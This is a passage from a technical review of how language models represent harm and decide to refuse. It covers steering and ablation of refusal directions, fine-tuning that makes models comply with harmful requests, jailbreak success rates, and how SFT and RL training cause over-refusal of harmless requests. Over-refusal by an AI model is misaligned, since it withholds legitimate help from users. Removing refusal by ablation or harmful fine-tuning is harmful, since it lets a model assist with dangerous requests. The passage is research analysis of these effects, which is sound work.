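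The bomb example complicates the claim that the refusal direction doesn't affect the model's judgement, since it did change the model's answer. But the answer changed from "Certainly" to "No", which would mean that making a bomb is harmless. More likely, the direction favours words of refusal, whatever they mean in context. In replies to readers of their forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers agree that the direction may work in this shallow way. They add that without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", a model steered towards refusal sometimes declines to answer and sometimes says something like "No". The test therefore shows that the two directions have different effects, but it doesn't purely measure the model's judgement.

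Reblitz-Richardson (2026) later tried to repeat the test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed results. Steering along a harm direction reversed 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's answers and 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. But in a stricter comparison with random directions of the same size, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's answers and pushed them towards "safe", so Reblitz-Richardson bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

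### Harm recognition after harmful fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues also examined models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. The models' behaviour had changed, but their activations at the end of a harmful instruction still fell near the harmful cluster. The abstract reports that the fine-tuning had "minimal impact" on this signal. In the score-and-threshold model, this means that the training left the score largely intact and mostly changed how it affects the response.

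Zhao and colleagues used the harm clusters to build a detector called Latent Guard, which flags a request by its activation, without needing the model's response. On jailbreak prompts that use persuasion, they report 75% accuracy for the detector inside Qwen2 and 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The detector also kept working after the harmful fine-tuning.

This is strong evidence that a model can start answering harmful requests while still recognizing them as harmful, but it covers only one kind of training. A model doesn't need to learn anything new about harm to accept harmful requests, whereas learning to separate borderline requests more accurately might require different scores.

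### Near-right angles and what they prove

If harm and refusal have separate representations, their directions might be expected to have a low cosine. Zhao and colleagues measured about 0.1 in Llama 2, and several papers from 2026 report similar results. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) found cosines of at most 0.10 at every layer of Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model for English and Indian languages. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) found only weak alignment in three models during multi-turn attacks. They approximated the refusal direction by comparing successful attacks with failed ones, and they made no interventions. *HARC* (2026) trains the two directions to act together. Before that training, their cosine in Llama-3.1-8B peaked around layer 12 and fell in the later layers.

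These low cosines are weaker evidence than they appear, because they depend on where researchers measure the directions. Reblitz-Richardson found that activations at the token just before the response vary along only about 9 to 15 effective dimensions in four models, compared with more than 30 at tokens within the text in three models. Content is easy to detect at tokens within the text, while the decision appears at the token before the response, so the two directions are likely to be nearly orthogonal whether or not the model uses one to compute the other.

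Activations at the token before the response occupy a narrow space, which also makes moderate cosines between directions likely by chance. In Olmo 3, the cosine between two decision directions at that token would need to exceed 0.41 to stand out from those between comparable random directions, while a few hundredths would be enough in the full activation space.

Measurements of the same model can suggest either that harm recognition and refusal are separate or that they are nearly identical. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson measured a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the harm direction at the end of the instruction and the refusal direction at a later token. When both directions came from the end of the instruction, the similarity was 0.977, but the overlap between the requests used to find them almost guaranteed a high value. Within the model's written reasoning, where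 the overlap mattered less, the similarity was 0.49.

The cosine between harm and refusal depends on the tokens and requests that researchers use, so a low value isn't a general property of the two.

| Model | Harm direction measured at | Refusal direction measured at | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | End of instruction | End of template | About 0.1 |
| Sarvam-30B | Input | The model's verdict | At most 0.10 |
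| GPT-OSS-20B | End of instruction | A later token | 0.16 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | End of instruction | End of instruction | 0.977 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Written reasoning | Written reasoning | 0.49 |

Other evidence that harm recognition and the decision to refuse can vary separately doesn't depend on this angle. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models the same harmful requests in ordinary conversation and in a setting where the model could act through software tools. Refusal rates were 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points lower with tools. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94.1% of the requests in conversation but only 9.6% with tools. Harm remained easy to detect in the activations, but at equal harm scores the models refused less readily when they had tools. The threshold for refusal can therefore move while the model still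 represents the harm. The threshold wasn't all that changed, since partly different sets of neurons supported the harm signal in the two settings.

Interventions give better evidence than angles between directions about how harm recognition and refusal are connected. In Sarvam-30B, a single push along the harm direction faded within about two layers. When Kompella and Mahajan repeated the push at every step of generation, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it would otherwise have answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. Random directions of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of cases. Kompella and Mahajan's refusal direction worked in at most one of five trials. Its low cosine with the harm direction is therefore weak evidence about what controls refusal, but the steering result suggests that the harm signal helps cause it.

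### Separating harm from alarming words

Harmful requests often contain alarming words, so a direction that seems to represent harm or refusal may partly represent vocabulary. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) ran a preregistered experiment that varied harmfulness and alarming vocabulary separately. Kwon took 120 requests of each of four kinds from existing datasets, and fixed the list of alarming words before looking at the results. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-1.5B refused each kind, and each kind's average harm score from a probe.

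| Requests | Refused | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, without them | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, but alarming in wording | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless and ordinary | 8% | 0.035 |

Refusal depended mainly on whether the request was harmful. The model refused every harmful request with or without alarming words, so adding them couldn't have raised the rate. Kwon therefore repeated the test on SmolLM2, which refuses less readily. It refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% without them, but only 12% of harmless requests with alarming words.

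The effect on harmless requests is less certain because the alarming ones came from XSTest and the ordinary ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The gap between 59% and 8% may partly reflect other differences between the datasets. The harmful requests all came from AdvBench, which *Intent Laundering* found to be full of overt cues, so some of them may sound alarming even without any word on Kwon's list.

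The experiment led Kwon to withdraw an earlier claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. Kwon had based the claim on an analysis of XSTest alone, which gave a cosine of about 0.1 between the harm and refusal directions in the deep layers. But on XSTest, most mismatches between harm and refusal occur when a model refuses harmless questions that contain alarming words. The supposed refusal direction had therefore partly captured alarming wording, which lowered the cosine.

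Despite the withdrawal, refusal doesn't always follow the harm score. The alarming but harmless questions had an average score of 0.225, so at most 45% of them can have scored 0.5 or more. The model refused 59%, so it must have refused at least 14% of the questions even though its own activations marked them as probably harmless, with scores below 0.5. Harm is still the main influence on refusal in this experiment.

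*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) tested how wording affects refusal in eight models. Inserting harm-related words into requests raised refusal rates, and subtracting a single direction, fitted separately to each model, removed 41% to 92% of the increase. Adding the direction while leaving the original requests unchanged raised refusal rates by 4 to 39 percentage points. Random directions of the same size changed them by at most 2 points. Much of the effect of wording therefore depends on one direction in each model, so steering along such a direction may change a model's sensitivity to words as well as its response to real harm.

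Patching can show more directly which information the refusal decision uses. Reblitz-Richardson took 42 pairs of matched requests that led Olmo 3 to opposite moral judgements, and exchanged parts of the activations within each pair. Exchanging only the part along the harm direction reproduced 33% of the full effect on the model's refusal signal. Exchanging 16 directions of moral content reproduced 24% of the effect on refusal but 66% of the effect on moral judgement. In this model, refusal seems to use a narrow harm signal and little of the broader moral information available.

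The harm direction explained only about a third of the effect on refusal, and with 42 pairs the difference between refusal and judgement is uncertain. Olmo 3 also refused only about 17% of the most severe requests in a related test, so the experiment measured a refusal signal in the activations more than actual refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, moral content reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal, compared with 59% for the harm direction alone. Refusal can therefore depend on different information in different models.

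### More than one refusal direction

Refusals also differ from one another. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found directions for 11 categories of refusal in three models. Some categories involved harm, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others involved incomplete questions, tasks the model couldn't do, or harmless requests that sounded dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and the directions for the safety categories were closer to one another than to the rest.

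Steering along any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. At the reported strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones across the directions. Such strong steering would hide most differences between directions, but the paper reports the same trade-off at lower strengths. Each direction shifted the models' threshold for refusing, but none made them better at telling the two kinds of request apart. The wording of the refusals did vary with the direction. For example, one direction produced moral objections, while another produced statements that the model has no body.

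Ablation revealed larger differences. Removing the direction for one category ended only 0% to 14.1% of Gemma's refusals on a mixed set of requests. Removing one direction found from a mixture of all 11 categories ended 81.1% of refusals in Gemma, 69.5% in Llama 3 and 87.1% in Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that refusals share a common core to which each category adds its own features. They found a similar pattern with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once.

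This conclusion is compatible with the experiments of Arditi and colleagues, who showed that changing one direction is enough to control most refusals of harmful requests, but not that it is the only such direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) had already used optimization to find cones of directions, each of which could control refusal. It also showed that two orthogonal directions can still influence each other when researchers intervene on them, which is another reason not to infer separate mechanisms from low cosine similarity.

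Over-refusal may have a more complicated structure than correct refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that the over-refusal direction diverged from the direction for harmful requests and varied between layers. It also took more dimensions to account for 80% of the variation in over-refusals than in correct refusals. Removing one general refusal direction is therefore unlikely to correct over-refusal precisely.

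### Which conclusions survive

The best-supported conclusion is that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it, or represent it as harmless and still refuse. The clusters found by Zhao and colleagues, their fine-tuned models, and the comparison of conversation with tool use all support this. These results involve different models and methods, and none depends on the harm and refusal directions being orthogonal.

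Kwon's experiment and the steering of Sarvam-30B both indicate that harm normally drives refusal, though wording and context can change the outcome. These results contradict the claim that refusal depends on a feature unrelated to harm. The available evidence doesn't establish how separate the harm and refusal directions are in general, since the measured cosine between them ranges from almost 0 to almost 1 depending on the token and the requests. It's safer to think of recognizing harm and deciding to refuse as connected steps, as in the score-and-threshold model, than as independent systems.

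An evaluation of a training method with these tools should compare harm scores from before and after training on the requests whose responses changed, using the same layer, token position and wording each time. If a probe trained on the original model fails on the fine-tuned one, a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model can show whether the information has disappeared or only moved to another direction. Any claim about what causes refusal also needs evidence from an intervention, with a random direction as the control.

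## Supervised fine-tuning on examples of refusal

The simplest form of SFT for safety adds harmful requests paired with refusals to ordinary instruction data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) showed that a small set of carefully designed examples made open models much safer, but too many made them refuse harmless requests as well. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* turns this result into a rule of thumb that if refusals make up about 5% of the training data, the model often responds safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

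### What the loss rewards

Training adjusts the model's weights θ to lower a loss, which for SFT is:

L(θ) = −average over (x, y) in D of [log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + …]

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to a token, x is a request, and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the example response y. The dataset D pairs ordinary requests with answers and harmful requests with refusals. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to each token of the example responses.

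Every response in D is an example to imitate, and none is marked as wrong. A harmful answer becomes less likely only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1. Suppose a model begins its response to a harmful request with "Sure" 60% of the time, "That" 30% of the time and "I" 10% of the time, and the example refusal begins with "I". The gradient raises the score of "I" in proportion to 0.9 and lowers the scores of "Sure" and "That" in proportion to 0.6 and 0.3. The loss penalizes "That" in the same way as "Sure", even though "That" could have begun a good refusal ("That would be dangerous").

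The loss also doesn't encode why a request deserves a refusal. Only the harmless examples in D train the model not to refuse everything, and they work well only if they resemble requests the model might wrongly refuse.

### Why similar refusals push in one direction

The first token of a refusal strongly influences what the model learns. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) derived this influence mathematically and tested it on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

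Let h be the last layer's activation just before the response begins. Each token k in the vocabulary has its own vector w_k, and the model gives the token a score o_k = w_k · h + b_k. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p_k. If the example refusal begins with token r, the loss on that token is:

ℓ = −log p_r = −o_r + log Σ exp(o_k)

The gradient of this loss with respect to the activation is:

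g = −w_r + Σ p_k · w_k

Both sums run over the whole vocabulary. A step against the gradient moves h towards w_r, the vector of the refusal's first token, and away from the average of all token vectors, weighted by the model's current probabilities. That average varies from request to request, but w_r depends only on how the refusal begins. If every refusal begins with "I", every harmful example contributes the same push towards the vector for "I".

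Stable rank measures how far a set of such pushes is spread over different directions. For a matrix M with one vector in each row, it is:

sr(M) = ‖M‖²_F / ‖M‖²₂

The numerator is the total squared length of the vectors, and the denominator is the part of that total along the strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the vectors are parallel, and k if they are divided equally among k perpendicular directions.

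Labunets proves that the stable rank of the first tokens themselves is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common one. In the proof, each of N refusals is a row with a 1 in the column for its first token and 0 everywhere else, so the total squared length of the rows is N. The strongest direction is the column of the most common token, and the part of the total along it is the number of refusals that begin with that token. The stable rank is the total divided by that part.

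| First tokens of ten refusals | Frequency of the commonest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|
| "I" ten times | 100% | 1 |
| "I" six times, "Sorry" twice, "That" once, "Unfortunately" once | 60% | 1.67 |
| Five different tokens, twice each | 20% | 5 |

A few unusual refusals have little effect on the stable rank. If nine in ten refusals begin with "I", the stable rank is 1.11 no matter how varied the other openings are.

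This formula describes the training targets, but the model's activations need not follow it exactly, because one change of weights can move different activations in different ways. Labunets therefore took a tiny training step on each example, recorded how the activations moved, and restored the weights. Across sets of 60 prompts, these movements had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3. In a middle layer, their main axis had an average cosine of 0.56 with the model's refusal direction, so training on first tokens accounts for part of that direction. This suggests one origin for the single direction that Arditi and colleagues found in 13 chat models. However, the evidence comes from one small model, and the derivation covers only the first token in SFT.

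A push that doesn't depend on the request could also cause over-refusal, because moving every activation towards "I" would lower the loss on all the refusals at once. This would be a threshold shift. Labunets did not measure over-refusal, but one experiment shows that SFT can teach a model to refuse harmless questions. It paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals and trained the model until it refused at least 60% of the time.

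### Refusal triggers

Harmful training requests also contain a lot of harmless material, and the model can learn to refuse that too. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but in the training data they are followed by a refusal as reliably as the deception is, so the model can lower its loss by relying on any of these features. The researchers call the harmless ones refusal triggers.

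To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. GPT-4o then rewrote these harmless versions at three levels, each less similar to the original. The researchers fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, a version that refuses very little, using a weighted loss:

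L = α · (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless answers)

Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions. After training on refusals alone (α = 1), it refused all of them and 96.4% of the least similar rewrites. When harmless answers had 80% of the weight (α = 0.2), it still refused 71.4% of the harmless versions but only 45.4% of the least similar rewrites. The model therefore refused less often when requests were less similar to the training data, as the trigger explanation predicts.

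As a remedy, the researchers trained the model to answer the triggers. They compared 248 harmless examples made from the triggers with about 22,000 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They tested both sets with ordinary SFT, prefilled SFT, in which each example refusal follows a few words of agreement, and reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. The table shows refusals of everyday requests (Koala) and of OR-Bench's hard harmless requests, and the attack success rate on 330 harmful instructions (HEx-PHI).

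| Method and model | Harmless training data | Koala refused | OR-Bench hard refused | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Llama 3 uncensored | Before training | 5.0% | 16.8% | 84.6% |
| | Alpaca | 57.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| | Trigger-matched | 21.1% | 59.2% | 2.1% |
| SFT, Qwen2.5 uncensored | Before training | 3.3% | 10.4% | 87.9% |
| | Alpaca | 43.3% | 99.6% | 0.3% |
| | Trigger-matched | 15.0% | 51.6% | 3.6% |
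| Prefilled SFT, Llama 2 | Before training | 7.8% | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| | Alpaca | 33.3% | 99.9% | 3.3% |
| | Trigger-matched | 12.2% | 55.3% | 5.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, Llama 3 uncensored | Before training | 5.0% | 16.8% | 84.6% |
| | Alpaca | 6.7% | 98.5% | 0.3% |
| | Trigger-matched | 4.4% | 57.1% | 9.7% |

The attack success rates for prefilled SFT come from a harder test, so they aren't comparable with the others. Under all three methods, the trigger-matched examples caused far less over-refusal than Alpaca did, but slightly more harmful compliance. The difference in over-refusal was largest on school mathematics problems. The Llama 3 model refused 95.8% of them after SFT with Alpaca, compared with 1.0% after SFT with the trigger-matched examples.

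After SFT on Xue and colleagues' data, both models refused more often than before training on every harmless test set, except that Qwen2.5 still refused none of the mathematics problems. On OR-Bench's hard requests, the refusal rates were still three to five times as high as before training. These results contradict the paper's claim that the data brought over-refusal below its level before training.

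The results allow a rough calculation of d′ and c for the Llama 3 model after SFT, using harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, another benchmark in the same study. With Koala as the harmless set, d′ is 2.03 after training with Alpaca and 2.21 with the trigger-matched data, while c rises from −1.20 to −0.30, so for everyday requests the trigger-matched data mostly moved the threshold back towards compliance. With OR-Bench's hard requests as the harmless set, d′ is −0.11 before training, −0.76 with Alpaca and 1.18 with the trigger-matched data. The value for Alpaca is negative because that model refused these harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones. The trigger-matched data therefore improved discrimination for borderline requests. Because the harmful and harmless requests come from different benchmarks and the study detected refusals by searching for phrases, the differences between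 models are more informative than the values themselves.

### The structure of a refusal

The wording of the example refusals matters as well as the choice of requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided each example into a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reasons that follow it, then trained models on different arrangements of the same material. The training data combined 1,024 ordinary instructions from Alpaca with 256 safety examples from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues. They started from base models, so no earlier safety training could affect the result.

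The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The harmful requests come from MaliciousInstruct and the harmless ones from XSTest. The judge counted partial and evasive answers to harmless requests as refusals.

| Example responses to harmful requests | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Statement, then reasons | 2% | 61% |
| Statement in the middle of the reasons | 3% | 42% |
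| Statement after the reasons | 4% | 40% |
| Statement only | 2% | 52% |
| Reasons only | 6% | 29% |
| Reasons only, in general terms | 2% | 34% |
| Reasons only, naming the requested action | 5% | 20% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reasons | 4% | 56% |
| One of 15 different statements, then reasons | 2% | 45% |

A model trained on refusal statements followed by reasons refused to explain how to blow up a balloon. The model trained on reasons alone gave instructions. When asked about blowing up a house, it still warned that this is illegal and dangerous. This warning counts as a refusal because it gives no help, although a search for refusal phrases would miss it.

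Removing the refusal statement improved discrimination, raising d′ from 1.77 to 2.11, although harmful compliance on MaliciousInstruct also rose from 2% to 6%. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, it stayed at 2%. The same pattern appeared in Mistral, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models, and in further tests of models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Response length doesn't explain the improvement, because cutting the reasons to one sentence, about as long as a refusal statement, kept most of the benefit. On four benchmarks that include jailbreak prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's average harmful compliance was 20% after training on reasons alone and 21% with statements included.

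Beginning every safety response with "Thank you for asking!" caused nearly as much over-refusal as beginning with a real refusal statement. The harm therefore seems to come largely from the repeated opening, as the first-token derivation would suggest. Kim and Kim also found that models trained with refusal statements were more certain of their first token on harmful and borderline requests. Using 15 different refusal statements helped, but giving reasons without a refusal statement worked better. This may be because reasons begin with words related to the request, while even varied refusal statements are unrelated to it.

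Another experiment tested whether refusal statements become attached to particular words. The researchers added a refusal statement only to the roughly 51 training responses whose requests contained one chosen word, and left the other responses with only reasons. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless requests containing it, down from 88%, and its answers to requests with the other words mostly changed little. The results for "drug" and "steal" were similar. The evidence for "money" is weaker, because compliance with those requests fell from 60% to 36% when "money" was the chosen word but also fell to 42% when any other word was chosen. With 50 test requests for each word, that 6-point difference is three requests.

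### Training on refusals alone

If the training data contains no harmless examples, nothing in the loss discourages the model from refusing everything. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) included this case as a baseline for their weight-editing method in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*. They used six instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models and five categories of request: crime, hate, health advice, legal opinions and sexual content. For each of the 30 combinations, they fine-tuned the model on about 700 requests from the category, each paired with a refusal, then tested it on 500 new requests from the category and 500 harmless ones.

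The fine-tuned models refused 93% to 100% of the requests they were meant to refuse, but they also refused 18.6% to 99.2% of harmless requests, up from 0.4% to 1.4% before training. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B refused at least 92% of harmless requests in every category. Gemma 3 4B had the lowest rate, 18.6%, after training on refusals in the hate speech category, but it refused 90.8% of harmless requests after training on refusals in the legal opinions category.

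The refusals came from a pool of more than 100 templates, so variety in wording did not prevent the collapse. However, all five example templates in the paper begin with "I" or "I'm". If the rest are similar, the first tokens had a stable rank close to 1.

### Choices open to a trainer

The easiest setting to change is the ratio of refusal examples to harmless ones. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning three models on mathematics problems, and found that better safety generally came with more over-refusal. The ratio therefore mainly moves the threshold for refusing. Its effect also depends on the dataset. With one safety dataset, a few examples greatly reduced the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again, perhaps because the model had overfitted to a narrow range of risks.

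Using too few refusals is a problem too. *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses* (2024) tested the method of Bianchi and colleagues with smaller safety sets and reports a notable rise in harmful responses. In one test, the attack success rate was 60.0% with 1,000 safety examples, 73.3% with 300 and 69.6% with 100. Judging by the percentages, the test probably used only about 45 prompts, so these differences are uncertain.

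The evidence is better for choosing harmless examples that closely match the harmful ones, because this can help the model tell the two apart. The match has to be close. When Xue and colleagues replaced their trigger-matched examples with rewrites that each dropped one detail, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, almost as high as with Alpaca. Matching also helped López-Ávila and colleagues, whose training against political manipulation had caused heavy over-refusal. They added pairs of political requests about the same event or institution, one asking for a factual explanation and the other asking the model to advocate or persuade. This sharply reduced over-refusal near the boundary, while refusals of the targeted requests stayed high. Verifying the pairs in an extra step brought no significant further improvement.

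A trainer can also have the model itself write the answers to harmless requests. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes doing this with WildJailbreak requests that are harmless but worded like jailbreaks. The model responds to each request four times, and one response that isn't a refusal becomes the training example. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of the requests produced a usable answer. If refusals had been spread evenly over the requests, 99.9% would have produced one. The model must therefore have refused some requests every time. The method discards those requests, although they most need a helpful example. A person or another model could write the missing answers.

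Varying the refusals is easy, but the evidence supports it only as an addition to harmless examples. The templates used by Kasliwal and colleagues show that it can't replace them. In Kim and Kim's experiment, varying the refusals reduced over-refusal from 61% to 45%, and leaving out the refusal statement reduced it further. Labunets found that variety made refusal more robust. When the chemistry refusals had up to 16 different first tokens, removing a single direction from the model's activations suppressed fewer of its refusals.

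Stopping training early has the least direct evidence. Labunets stopped each run at the first checkpoint with a refusal rate of at least 60%, but only to compare models at similar refusal rates. Indirect evidence comes from another baseline, for which Kasliwal and colleagues trained one copy of Gemma 3 4B to refuse requests about crime and another to comply with them. They then added the difference between the two copies' weights to the original model at increasing strength.

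| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 83.6% | 2.2% |
| 1.5 | 96.0% | 7.8% |
| 2.0 | 99.2% | 42.0% |

The last 3.2-point rise in refusals of harmful requests came with a 34.2-point rise in over-refusal. If SFT follows a similar curve, most of the over-refusal would come late in training, when refusals of harmful requests have almost stopped rising. It may not, because scaling a change in weights is different from training for longer. A trainer can check by saving checkpoints during the run and measuring over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests at each one.

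## Reinforcement learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning scores responses that the model writes itself, so unlike SFT, it can penalize needless refusals as well as harmful answers. The difference in reward between refusing and answering affects how far the boundary moves, and variation in that difference across requests affects whether the model gets better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

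### The training loop

RLHF usually starts from a model already trained with SFT. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference model. For each training request, the model being trained samples one or more responses, a reward model trained on human judgements scores them, and a weight update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The cycle then repeats with samples from the updated model.

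Reward models make errors, and a model that maximizes the score without limit tends to exploit them. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a request x, training tries to maximize:

J(π) = (average of r(x, y) over responses y from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model and r(x, y) is the reward for response y. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. It is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over responses from π. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty.

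### How a reward changes the odds of refusal

The model that maximizes J is the optimal policy, and it has an exact formula:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check that this policy is the best one, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β · log [π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x), and substitute it into J. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving:

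J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so J is largest at π*.

Now suppose that every refusal of x earns the reward r_refuse and every answer earns r_answer. The odds of refusal are the probability of refusing divided by the probability of answering. Summing π* over all refusals, summing it over all answers and dividing one sum by the other removes Z(x). Taking logarithms gives:

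log-odds of refusal after training = log-odds before training + (r_refuse − r_answer)/β

For example, suppose a model refuses a request 30% of the time, the reward is 0.5 higher for answering than for refusing, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.5. The odds of refusal start at 0.3/0.7 = 0.429. The log-odds fall by 0.5/0.5 = 1, which multiplies the odds by e⁻¹, or 0.368, and lowers them to 0.158. The probability of refusal is then 0.158/1.158, or about 14%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the same reward difference would reduce the probability from 30% to about 0.3%.

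Rewards usually vary among refusals and among answers. The formula still holds if r_refuse stands for β · log [average of exp(r/β)] over the reference model's refusals, and r_answer for the same quantity over its answers. This average gives extra weight to the best-scoring responses, so a bonus for polite refusals can make refusal more likely, even if the developers only wanted to improve the tone.

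### Constant and varying gaps

Let g(x) be the reward gap r_refuse − r_answer for request x. In the score-and-threshold model, training turns the probability of refusal into:

P(refuse | x) = σ(k · s(x) − b + g(x)/β)

If g is the same for every request, it has the same effect as changing b, so training only shifts the threshold. If the gap favours refusal for harmful requests and answering for harmless ones, training can make the model better at distinguishing the two. The table shows the effect of both kinds of gap on the three requests used earlier, with β = 0.5 and the original k = 10 and b = 5.

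| Reward gap | Python process | Pyrotechnics | Killing a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 98% |
| 0.5 for answering, on every request | 2% | 27% | 95% |
| 0.5 for answering the Python question, 0.5 for refusing the question about killing, none for pyrotechnics | 2% | 50% | 99% |

The varying gap must also contain information that the model's harm score lacks. If the gap rises in proportion to s(x), training increases k. The model then responds more decisively, but it still ranks requests in the same order and keeps refusing harmless requests that score higher than harmful ones.

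These formulas describe where training would end if it were ideal and could set the probabilities for each request separately. A real model uses the same weights for every request, so rewarding it for refusing harmful requests can also change its responses to harmless requests that never appeared in training.

### Rewards from human ratings and from rules

A reward model can learn a nearly constant gap by accident. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes such a case at OpenAI. Annotators rated four responses to each safety-related request on a scale from 1 to 7, and a reward model was trained on the ratings. The first language model trained with this reward model had a perfect safety score but refused every harmless request in the test set. The researchers found that the data contained too few low-rated refusals of harmless requests, so the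 reward model had not learned to give such refusals low scores. They had to fix the data before continuing.

Their alternative was to write the desired behaviour as rules. A language model acts as grader and estimates the probability φᵢ that each of about 20 simple statements is true of a response, such as that it contains a short apology or judgemental language. The total reward is:

R_total = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

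R_helpful comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings. The researchers fit the weights w on synthetic responses so that ideal responses outrank flawed ones, and flawed ones outrank unacceptable ones. The rules depend on whether the policy calls for a refusal or an answer, so the reward gap can change sign between requests. The method needed only 518 human-labelled responses, which the researchers used to tune the grader's instructions.

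The table compares three versions of OpenAI's largest test model, all trained by reinforcement learning. The harmful WildChat requests come from real conversations.

| Reward | Unsafe responses, WildChat | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, internal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 30.7% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| With human safety ratings | 0.2% | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| With rules | 4.0% | 0.5% | 5.1% |

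Mu and colleagues summarize the balance between safety and over-refusal with an F1 score, which is high only if a model does well on both. In a human evaluation, the model trained with rules scored 97.1 and the one trained with human ratings scored 91.7. But a model can raise its F1 score just by moving to a better threshold. Counting safe responses to the WildChat requests as refusals gives a rough d′ of 3.1 for the helpfulness-only model, 4.6 with human ratings and 4.3 with rules. Both safety rewards improved discrimination, but the rules improved it no more than the ratings did. The rules scored higher on F1 because they led to a threshold that caused less over-refusal. The d′ estimates are imprecise because a single question makes up 0.5% of the XSTest questions.

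Two further experiments with the rules fit the distinction between constant and varying gaps. Changing the ratio of requests to refuse and requests to answer in the training data traded safety against over-refusal, as a threshold shift would. Using a larger grader reduced over-refusal while safety stayed about the same, so the model better distinguished requests to refuse from requests to answer. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly and the smallest 44%, so a more accurate grader probably gave each request a more suitable reward.

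### Training a small model to reason about safety

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, tested how the mixture of requests affects the boundary between refusal and compliance. Their method, TARS (Training Adaptive Reasoners for Safety), teaches a model to write out its reasoning before it responds. They applied the method to Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that didn't originally reason this way.

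TARS begins with a short round of SFT. The researchers collected 1,000 harmful requests, had the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 respond to each four times, and kept about 3,600 examples. They deliberately stopped training early. A longer round at a higher learning rate made the model's responses less varied and led to a worse trade-off after reinforcement learning. This may be because the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so reinforcement learning can do little with a response that the reference model almost never gives.

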